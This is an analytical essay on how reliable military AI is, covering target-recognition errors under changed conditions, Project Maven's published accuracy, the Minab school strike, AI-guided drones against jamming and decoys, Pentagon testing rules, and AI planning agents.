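Take an imaginary program that tells missile launchers from lorries by a single measurement, such as the length of an object's outline. Launchers average 1.28 standard deviations above the program's dividing line and lorries 1.28 below it, so its sensitivity, d′, is 2.56 and it labels 90 per cent of each correctly. If the two kinds of vehicle are equally common in training, the correct confidence for an object at a distance x from the dividing line is

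confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.56x))

On the line, x is 0 and the confidence is 50 per cent. One standard deviation away, the confidence is 93 per cent, and three away it is over 99.9 per cent.

Now suppose a new camera angle adds 2.56 standard deviations to every vehicle's measured length. Lorries then measure as long as launchers did before, and launchers measure longer than almost anything in the training images. The table shows the results for 100 launchers and 500 lorries.

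| | Familiar angle | New angle |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers labelled correctly | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Lorries labelled correctly | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 25% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 92% |

Accuracy falls sharply and confidence rises slightly. The figures resemble Simpson's only because of the mix of vehicles in the example, so they are not a reconstruction of his test. But they show that a program can be confidently wrong without any unusual fault. The formula measures how far an object is from the dividing line and ignores whether the training data included anything like it.

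Real programs combine many measurements, but they can go wrong in the same way. Many also choose from a fixed list of labels, with confidences that must add up to 100 per cent. If the list contains only "launcher" and "lorry", the program has to label a school bus as one or the other, and it may well do so with high confidence.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Engineers can try to make software flag images that are too unfamiliar for it to label reliably. The simplest method is to reject labels with low confidence, which would not work in the example above because confidence went up. Another is to measure how much each new image differs from the training images and flag those that differ too much. A third is to train several programs separately and flag any image that they label differently.

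In the example, the distance method would flag many of the launchers, even though the program labelled them correctly, because they now measure more than nearly all the vehicles in training. It would pass most of the lorries because they measure the same as launchers used to. A real program takes many other measurements, and some of them might distinguish the lorries from launchers. But the method can't help if an unfamiliar object matches a familiar one in everything the program measures.

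These methods also raise false alarms, and if unfamiliar images are rare, most of the images they flag will be familiar. They would be far more useful after a wholesale change like the one in the Air Force test. If a method flags 90 per cent of unfamiliar images and 5 per cent of familiar ones, such a change would raise the share of images it flags from about 5 per cent to 90 per cent.

A change in the labels can also be a warning. The imaginary program labeled 140 of the 600 vehicles as launchers at the familiar angle and 550 at the new one. Someone should check whether the enemy has brought up many more launchers or something is wrong with the program.

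People can often spot a change in conditions without statistics. The Air Force's testers, for example, knew that they had switched sensors. A military could keep a list of the sensors, angles, seasons and terrain it has tested a program with, and treat the program's labels as unproven in other conditions. This would have caught the Air Force's change of sensor, but it would miss changes that nobody thought to list.

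The next step is to check some labels by hand. If a program is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that it labels ten or fewer of 20 independent images correctly is less than one in 100,000. A program that is right 25 per cent of the time will nearly always do that badly. Twenty images can therefore expose a collapse in accuracy, although showing that a system rarely fails, as with the AI-flown F-16, takes hundreds or thousands of trials without a failure. In a war, it is hard to know the right answers, since an analyst may have only the same unclear picture as the software.

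### Maven's published accuracy

The best-known recognition software in military use belongs to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes from Maven's target-recognition models in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The system is a platform, built largely by the company Palantir, that puts the models' detections on a map with data from many other sources and helps users choose a weapon. An accuracy figure for the models therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole platform.

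*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven. Special forces in Somalia tried the first models at the end of 2017, found them useless and disconnected them. Later models sometimes helped, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

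The most widely quoted figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent.

The figures of under half and 60 per cent may not measure the same thing, so they don't necessarily show progress. The Somalia figure is the predictive value, or the share of detections that were right. The later one seems to be the share of objects that Maven identified, which doesn't measure how often it reported objects that weren't there. A program could improve on one measure and get worse on the other just by changing its decision threshold.

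Maven also had trouble in new surroundings, which its engineers partly overcame. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, asked their suppliers for better algorithms and retrained them overnight, partly on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and the software began to find things. Kraus reports that by May the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, including 267 on its busiest day.

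This is a real success at coping with change, but people did the adapting, and they had fresh data and some time. The count of 267 also measures how much the Army sent, not how much of it was right. Retraining was easier because a long column of tanks provided many examples of what the software had to learn.

Moving the models from satellite pictures to drones has gone less well. Developers fed the models many images of Chinese ships, and the models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says automatic target recognition has not succeeded on these drones. She attributes this partly to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone.

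Some planners told her that less accurate software might be acceptable at sea, in an area that civilian ships had been told to leave. This makes some sense, because if nearly everything in the area is hostile, most detections will be of real targets, even with mediocre software. But the argument depends on civilians having received the warning and left, and on the software not mistaking friendly ships for hostile ones.

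None of these figures is a reliable guide to Maven's performance in late 2026. CSIS says that by all accounts the platform has improved dramatically since the Army's exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no current accuracy figure. The evidence it cites is mostly about speed and volume. In those exercises, about 20 people using the platform matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the platform helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets. These productivity gains are impressive, but they don't show whether the targets were correct.

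### The strike on the school in Minab

On that first day, 28 February 2026, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission found that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

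The best-supported explanation is that the Americans used old information. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. Two sources told Reuters (2026) the same about the data, while The Washington Post (2026) described a probable intelligence error on the target list. Sources in a report carried by Egypt Independent said the military had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An official told the same outlet that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

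Some information that could have prevented the strike was already available. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public sources showed a school there and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It adds that the target database is old, that its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and that in 2020 congressional auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

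Less is known about the human checks. A source told The Intercept (2026) that checking a target normally means comparing it with other intelligence and examining the site, and any civilians there, in as near to real time as possible. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to reverify old intelligence. Semafor's experts did not know whether anyone had requested a review comparing new satellite pictures with old ones. Without that comparison, they said, a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Human Rights Watch (*Iran*, 2026) considers the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

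AI's role remains disputed. The commander of US Central Command confirmed that his forces were using advanced AI tools to process data, according to Amnesty International UK, but this doesn't show that AI selected or checked the school. Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an opinion piece, says that the tragedy "was blamed on AI's use of old data" and calls it a joint failure of man and machine. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report in which unnamed people say that Maven recommended the site and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. If the investigation confirmed this, it would be direct evidence of misplaced trust, but it is a second-hand account of anonymous claims.

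David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because a person can make the final decision based on a software recommendation. The Pentagon could settle much of it by publishing its investigation. Lawmakers demanded this in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not done so by 23 October.

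If the reports about the data are right, the error at Minab was in a record that had once been correct, or at least plausible, but that nobody updated after the site changed. It is not a known case of recognition software mistaking a school for a base. The problem is similar to the one in the Air Force test, except that the site changed rather than the sensor. A ten-year-old database entry looks as authoritative as a new one unless somebody dates it and acts on the date.

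Speed makes such errors harder to catch. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. If the information on one target in 1,000 were wrong, about 13 of those targets would be wrong sites. When software assembles a strike plan in minutes, an error already in an old record can lead to a strike before anyone checks the record again.

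Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help. The Decoder mentions that software could automatically compare entries with a public service such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine, which would spare an analyst the tedious work of comparing thousands of entries by hand. But a check only helps if it uses different information. An AI tool and an analyst who both consult the same outdated record will reach the same wrong conclusion, just as two Patriot radars could both show the same nonexistent missile.

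### The comparison with people

People also misidentify targets. TRT World recalls that in 1999, long before Maven, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, which the director of the CIA blamed partly on poor database maintenance. According to Kraus, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021 without the use of Maven. One member of the Maven team argued that those civilians would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on drone cameras sooner. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

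The published figures contradict him, at least for the version of Maven that identified 60 per cent of objects when analysts identified 84 per cent. But he is right that it makes no sense to judge software against perfection. It is more useful to compare it with people working in the same conditions, with the same images and the same amount of time.

Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather, but Military Times gives no figure for analysts looking at the same poor images, so the two cannot be compared. If analysts would have managed 70 per cent, an operator should ignore Maven in fog, but if they would have managed only 25, Maven might still be the better of two bad options, and commanders should perhaps not strike on the basis of either.

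The case for using software also depends on how much time people have to examine the images. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Without software, nobody would look at most of them. But when a commander is deciding whether to strike a particular building, a few people could usually find the time to examine recent pictures of it.

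The way a military combines people and software may matter more than which of them is better alone. Suppose Maven's 60 per cent and the analysts' 84 per cent are hit rates, and the two make their mistakes independently. If both search every image and someone follows up anything that either finds, they miss 0.40 × 0.16 of the targets, or about 6 per cent. If analysts look only at what Maven has flagged, they can't find more than 60 per cent. Having both search every image takes far more of the analysts' time, however, and produces both sets of false alarms.

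In practice, the person's and the program's mistakes won't be fully independent. Fog hides a vehicle from both, so adding a second observer helps least in the difficult conditions that call for one. Their judgements can also become less independent if the person gets into the habit of accepting the program's conclusions. One officer described to Manson how he approved the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been right every time, but at that pace his approval added little to the evidence that the targets were real.

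## Drones against jamming and deception: reliability when the enemy adapts

Snow or a new camera angle can ruin a recognition program's accuracy by accident, but in Ukraine each side deliberately tries to make the other's drones miss, and looks for a new method when the old one stops working. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, estimates that drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. The war therefore offers unusually good evidence of how long a measured success rate lasts.

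### How jamming works, and how a drone can finish an attack alone

Many attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. The pilot's commands and the video both travel by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies the drone uses, and if the noise is strong enough, the drone can no longer pick out the commands.

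A jammer on the target gains an advantage as the drone approaches, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful, and the drone is 100 metres from the jammer and 10 kilometres from the pilot, the noise reaching the drone is (10,000 / 100)², or 10,000, times as strong as the commands. Better antennas, relay drones and changes of frequency help the pilot, but the link still tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when aim matters most. Trees and hills can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

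Satellite navigation is even easier to jam, because its signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are very faint when they arrive. Jamming leaves the receiver without a position. An enemy can also "spoof" the receiver by sending imitation signals, which make it report a wrong position that may look normal.

Terminal guidance lets the drone finish its attack without the pilot. A typical version works like this:

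1. The pilot flies within sight of the target and marks it on the video.
2. The software stores the appearance of that part of the image.
3. In each new frame, it looks for the part that matches best.
4. It steers to keep that part where it should be if the drone is on course to hit.
5. It repeats this many times a second until impact, with or without a radio link.

Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (May 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones use machine vision for the last several hundred metres. Longer-range drones also have to find their way to the target area. They do this by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images, according to the Ukrainian ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

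Software that only follows part of an image can't detect whether the pilot marked a real tank. It can also switch to something similar nearby if smoke or a tree hides the target. More advanced systems recognise targets themselves, but they are less common than the phrase "AI drone" suggests. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) describes the Tyuvik, a light Russian drone that homes in on a target an operator has chosen. A year later, CSIS found that no one had fielded a drone that was truly autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia's V2U came closest.

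Other crews avoid radio and control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. Nobody can jam the cable, though it can snag or break. StrategyPage's *Winning* says 32 per cent of Ukrainian drones and 24 per cent of Russian ones are guided this way, but these figures are probably rough.

### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The best-known figures come from officials, researchers, manufacturers and one pilot, and they measure different things. In summer 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The official expected AI-guided drones to reach about 80 per cent. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, estimates that autonomous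 navigation raises success rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

Jakub Jajcay, a foreign volunteer, flew FPV drones in Donbas in late 2024 and early 2025. He later wrote in War on the Rocks that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included the missions his team had turned down because it knew they would fail.

| Evidence | Conditions | Without guidance | With guidance |
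|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, summer 2024 | Manual drones under jamming | 30–50% | About 80% (forecast) |
| Jajcay, 2024–25 | One team's sorties in Donbas | 43% | – |
| CSIS, March 2025 | Ukrainian drones in general | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Bumblebee quadcopter, spring 2025 | More than 1,000 combat flights | – | Above 70% |

The figure for the Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone from a company backed by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, is the kind makers advertise, and it is quoted without the range, the weather or the strength of the jamming. CSIS is independent of the makers, but its comparison is not based on a trial in which the same crews flew both kinds of drone at the same targets. Jajcay's count is the clearest about what it includes, but it covers only one team. The evidence that guidance helps is fairly strong, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

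The benefit of terminal guidance must also vary with the jamming. Suppose 90 per cent of drones get within sight of a target, the control link holds through the final approach in 45 per cent of those cases, and 90 per cent of the drones still under control then hit. The hit rate is 0.90 × 0.45 × 0.90, or 36 per cent. If terminal guidance brings 95 per cent of those drones through the final approach, the hit rate rises to 77 per cent. Where jamming is light and the link holds 95 per cent of the time anyway, the same guidance adds nothing, so a maker could truthfully report either a large gain or none, depending on the jamming.

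### Success rates that fall and recover

The Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that it hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the same shell hit its targets 6 per cent of the time.

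FPV drones went through the same decline more slowly, then recovered. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, argued in July 2026 that Jajcay had been right to be disillusioned at the time, but that AI guidance had since largely solved the problem. According to the site, AI guidance came into large-scale use in 2025 on short-range FPV drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The timing supports this explanation, though crews also gained experience and changed tactics over the same period.

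Russia has recovered from countermeasures too. On 3 December 2026, Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* reported that Russian guided bombs had become much more accurate during the year, which researchers attributed to modernised satellite navigation. Anyone in Ukraine who had learned to count on jamming against these bombs now trusted it too much.

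An opponent can also adapt by launching more drones, even if each one is no more likely to get through. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones by September 2026. President Zelenskyy said Russian documents showed large planned spending on such drones and similar weapons for 2027, which the headline puts at $12 billion. At the current rate, 45 of every 100 drones get through. If Russia launched 300 and Ukraine's interception rate rose to 70 per cent, 90 would get through, twice as many despite the higher rate.

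Ukraine's interception rate was still improving in October, but Euronews warned in *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) that disruptions to Starlink, a satellite internet service, threatened this progress. Defences that depend on an outside service can become less reliable even when their own equipment works properly.

How fast a maker responds to countermeasures can matter more than how well its drone works at first. Suppose a drone hits its target 80 per cent of the time for six weeks, until the enemy finds a countermeasure, and then 20 per cent of the time until the maker finds a fix. If the fix takes two weeks, the drone averages 65 per cent over the whole cycle. If it takes 26 weeks, the average is 31 per cent. A rival drone that starts at 70 per cent and also falls to 20 per cent after six weeks, but is fixed in two weeks, averages 57.5 per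 cent, nearly twice as much as the first drone with the 26-week fix.

### Why an average overstates performance against an opponent

Unlike bad weather, an opponent studies a drone's failures and causes them again. A test average weights each kind of case by how often it came up in the test, so it can overstate the drone's reliability against an opponent who tries to make its worst cases the most common ones.

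Two imaginary systems recognise military vehicles. System A is right 95 per cent of the time, and its only errors are that it misses every vehicle with branches tied across the front, as 5 per cent of the test vehicles had. System B is right only 85 per cent of the time, but it misses vehicles at random, so any vehicle has a 15 per cent chance of escaping notice on each pass, whatever its crew does.

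| Share of enemy vehicles with branches | System A is right | System B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (as in the test) | 95% | 85% |
| 15% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 80% | 20% | 85% |

System A is better only while fewer than 15 per cent of vehicles have branches. If the enemy knows nothing about the system and its vehicles initially resemble those in the test, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the first 60 it sends will have branches. Someone must then work out why that vehicle survived, which could take much longer, but after that every crew can add branches.

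System B lets more vehicles escape at first, but the enemy learns nothing useful from the escapes, because repeating what a lucky crew did works only 15 per cent of the time. A second pass also helps System B, which misses the same vehicle twice only about 2 per cent of the time if its errors are independent, while System A will miss a vehicle with branches on every pass.

System A could still be the better purchase if its maker fixes errors quickly. Engineers can reproduce A's error and probably fix it by training on vehicles with branches, whereas scattered errors like B's may come from a poor camera, which retraining can't fix. Most real systems have errors of both kinds, and the overall score doesn't show the proportion of each. To measure it, a tester has to recreate each failure with small changes and see whether it recurs.

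### The Marines and the traffic circle

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, describes a real search for such a weakness. Engineers on a DARPA project spent six days training a detection system on US Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, the engineers parked it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from a distance and touch it undetected.

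All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled as they shuffled forward, and one stripped a fir tree and walked up dressed in its branches. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and none of these looked enough like a person walking.

A human guard would almost certainly have noticed the Marines giggling inside the box. The Marines found several ways past the detector in one day without having its software or training data, so an opponent may need to know little about a system to defeat it. The engineers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data, but they still would not have known what the next group of Marines would try. The story is an anecdote that a DARPA official told Scharre, so it doesn't show how often current detectors fail.

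The 3/n rule for clean flight records doesn't apply here either, because it assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. A thousand correct detections of walking Marines put a likely upper bound on the error rate for walking Marines, but they are almost no evidence of how often the system would miss a Marine in a box.

### Decoys

Decoys are meant to cause false alarms, whereas a Marine hiding in a box is trying to cause a miss. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russia sends cheap decoy drones among its armed ones so that Ukraine will waste interceptors on them.

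Decoys reduce the predictive value of an alarm because they resemble targets and because the enemy decides how many to build. Suppose a detector recognises 90 per cent of real launchers and mistakes 80 per cent of good decoys for launchers. With four decoys for each launcher, it reports 0.9 real launchers for every 3.2 decoys, so only 22 per cent of its alarms are right. A false-alarm rate that the maker measured on ordinary lorries would not reflect this.

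If the pilot marks a decoy, terminal guidance makes the drone more likely to hit it, and a careless count would record that hit as a success. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports that a drone pilot known as Mex told Reuters about a strike on "what appeared to be a Russian tank". It may well have been a tank, but reports of hit rates should separate how often drones reach the marked target from how often pilots mark the right one.

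Decoys can also damage trust. If most of a detector's alarms are for plywood decoys, operators may start ignoring it, as people do in cry-wolf experiments, which would make the real launchers safer. So an enemy may gain from decoys even after operators learn they exist. Whether operators should keep responding depends on the same costs as before. A 22 per cent chance of finding a launcher may justify sending a drone that costs a few hundred dollars, but it may not justify firing a cruise missile.

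Once a jammer has cut the link, nobody can call off a drone that has locked on to the wrong object. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, which is also where no human can step in. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence. With terminal guidance, the pilot could take those seconds before marking the target, but a human would have no chance to decide if the system looked for targets after losing its link.

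### How soldiers decide which drones to trust

Crews can rarely check a maker's figures, but they see many of their own attacks succeed or fail. Mex, who served near Kharkiv with the 58th Separate Rifle Brigade, said of his hit at about 20 kilometres, "Without additional guidance we wouldn't have reached it". He is probably right about that shot, but his account is weak evidence of a hit rate because pilots have little reason to tell reporters about the drones that missed.

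Distrust can also go out of date. Jajcay had good grounds for his low opinion of the drones he flew, but if Trench Art is right, someone who judged the drones of 2026 by that opinion would have trusted them too little. Personal experience is convincing because it comes from real combat, but when each side keeps countering the other's technology, it may describe a drone and a jammer that are both obsolete.

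Reputation lets crews learn from one another's experience. The American veterans whom Anderson and Mun interviewed relied on it heavily, but similar interviews with Ukrainian drone crews are scarce. Ukrainian units do have some say in which drones they get. They earn points for strikes confirmed on video and can spend them on drones in Brave1 Market, a state-backed online market, so a maker with a bad reputation at the front should lose orders. The points reward hits, however, and don't by themselves show how many drones a unit used. A neighbouring unit's praise may also mislead if that unit faces a weaker jammer.

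Speed of repair probably matters to crews because, as in the example above, a drone that stops working is useless until somebody fixes it. Ukrainian drones are well suited to quick repair. CSIS describes modular FPV drones with interchangeable equipment that units can adapt quickly, and reports in a later paper that the three to six people behind each FPV strike include an engineer. A crew that can replace a failed drone's radio overnight has some reason to trust that drone the next day. As with drone wingmen, though, the crew needs to know which software version the drone is running.

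American soldiers are starting to do similar trials without an enemy. In August 2026, soldiers at Fort Bragg flew the second version of the Bumblebee in an obstacle-breaching exercise, and they and the makers collected feedback (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). The same month, in the Atlantic Council report *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) called for faster feedback between soldiers and industry, and for training that leads to "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". Companies that sell military AI helped pay for the report, but Daniels also called for tests they might not welcome, under battlefield conditions that were not part of the AI's training.

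### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule on testing autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Under its definition of failure, a weapon that misses because of jamming, spoofing or decoys has still failed.

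The U.S. Department of Defense's first version, issued in 2012, already mentioned adaptive adversaries but not their countermeasures. It also said that testing and other measures would "ensure" this performance. Scharre (2023) calls the revised text's "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no set of tests can ensure success against an enemy who hasn't yet decided what to do. But the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient.

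Its instructions for testing cover the whole life of a weapon:

- Testers check hardware and software, including resistance to repeated cyber attacks, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
- For AI, they must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data.
- After the first operational tests, the services collect data and retest changes to make sure that critical safety features still work.
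- The services watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for more testing.

The requirement for rapid reprogramming is unusual because it tests the maker's ability to adapt as well as the weapon's current performance. Ukrainian experience suggests this is sensible.

Autonomous weapons that choose their own targets generally also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. They need a new review if the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the approved case. A weapon with terminal guidance does not need this senior review if an operator selects the target, because the directive then classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, but the testing rules still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases.

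The directive leaves test design largely to the Pentagon's testing officials and the armed services. Engineers can start by varying the jamming in simulation and on a range, where they control the conditions. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers can use the weapon against a team that plays the enemy. If that team follows a script, it tests only the countermeasures the script's author thought of. To play an adaptive adversary, the team has to see which attempts worked and try again, as the Marines could. The useful results are how many attempts the team needed to find a repeatable failure, how far performance fell when the team exploited that failure every time, and how long the makers took to fix it.

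On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared in late July. There was no sign of a published revision by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

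The order aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that shorter testing could lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that an American ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. The enemy would then be looking for the error that did the most political damage, which a test of average accuracy could easily miss.

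There is also a good argument for speed, because if a countermeasure appears within six weeks, a year of testing before each update would leave soldiers with a weapon the enemy had already learned to beat. CSIS argues that the United States should experiment with autonomy in its own exercises now, because Russia is learning from each engagement. Short tests after every update, with a permanent opposing team, would suit this kind of war better than one long test before the first update, but they would need more testers.

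*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a draft defence bill, which a Senate committee finished in June, would make testing against adaptive adversaries a legal requirement and create a record of failures and near misses. The bill would give the job of checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

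## AI agents in command posts: when past accuracy says little about the next plan

People can count how often a drone hits its target, even when an enemy is jamming it. A plan of attack or a forecast of what the enemy intends is much harder to score. The US military is now giving some of this planning and forecasting to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and decide what information to look up and which software tools to use.

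On 25 June 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, launched a project called Agent Network. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project and describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Palantir, one of the two named suppliers, makes the Maven Smart System, which more than 100,000 personnel now use, according to Harper's (2026) *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

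The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. It also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but did not say what the tests would measure or what result would count as passing.

The Army's related programme, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), links a formation's sensors, weapons and software so that commanders can exchange data quickly and add AI programs as they appear. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that the contract will first extend NGC2's shared data layer to I Corps, whose four divisions may be thousands of miles apart in the Pacific. Senior leaders called a desert test in July a success, although soldiers had to cool the hardware with T-shirts soaked in ice water. The overheating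 was obvious, but it would be much harder to tell whether the system had led a staff to a worse plan than it would have written without it.

### Why a false-alarm rate doesn't suit a plan

To calculate a false-alarm rate, a tester needs to know which cases had no target. A mine detector's alarm is false if divers find a rock at the spot it flagged. But suppose an agent forecasts an attack on a bridge, the commander reinforces the bridge, and the enemy attacks somewhere else. The forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right until the reinforcements changed the enemy's mind. Even captured documents might not settle the matter if the enemy commander had not yet decided where to attack.

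Plans are also hard to judge by their results, because a commander can carry out only one and never sees how the others would have turned out. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation.

A single result is therefore weak evidence of how good the planner is. Suppose a good planning agent's plans succeed 70 per cent of the time and a mediocre one's succeed 50 per cent of the time, and a commander thinks the agent is equally likely to be either. After one success, the chance that it is good rises only to 58 per cent (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5)). After one failure, it falls to 38 per cent. The commander would need about 40 comparable operations to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, and the software would probably change long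 before then.

Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Puzzles have a right answer, and more data and computing power can help find it. Mysteries, such as an enemy's intentions, have no objectively correct solution that anyone can check. Most military plans contain both. Whether the trucks carry enough fuel for the route is a puzzle, and a tester can score an agent's answer to it.

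Some forecasts can also be checked against what happened, such as whether an enemy brigade will cross a river by Friday. If an agent attaches probabilities to such forecasts, testers can grade them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Testers need many forecasts for the score to be meaningful, and it covers only questions with definite answers, which may not be the ones a commander most needs help with.

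### Pfaff's argument for judging fit

Pfaff accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies vehicles, because an operator can in principle check its labels and engineers can retrain it. For plans and forecasts of intent, he would instead judge how well the people, software, data and procedures together fit the combat environment.

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) gives an example in which sensors find armoured vehicles in a valley, spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. A model flags the pattern as unusual, and soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences. The soldiers set the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation, and it updates its assessment as evidence comes in. This is abductive reasoning, which goes from surprising evidence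 to the most plausible explanation. That explanation may still be false, so the soldiers have to keep testing it.

Pfaff divides fit into three parts. Representation is how accurately and clearly the system presents what matters without overwhelming the staff. Inference is how well people and software together produce plausible explanations that can guide action. Adaptation is whether feedback leads them to revise those explanations and make better decisions over time. A commander would assess all three repeatedly and treat a decline as a sign that the staff's understanding matched the battlefield less closely than before.

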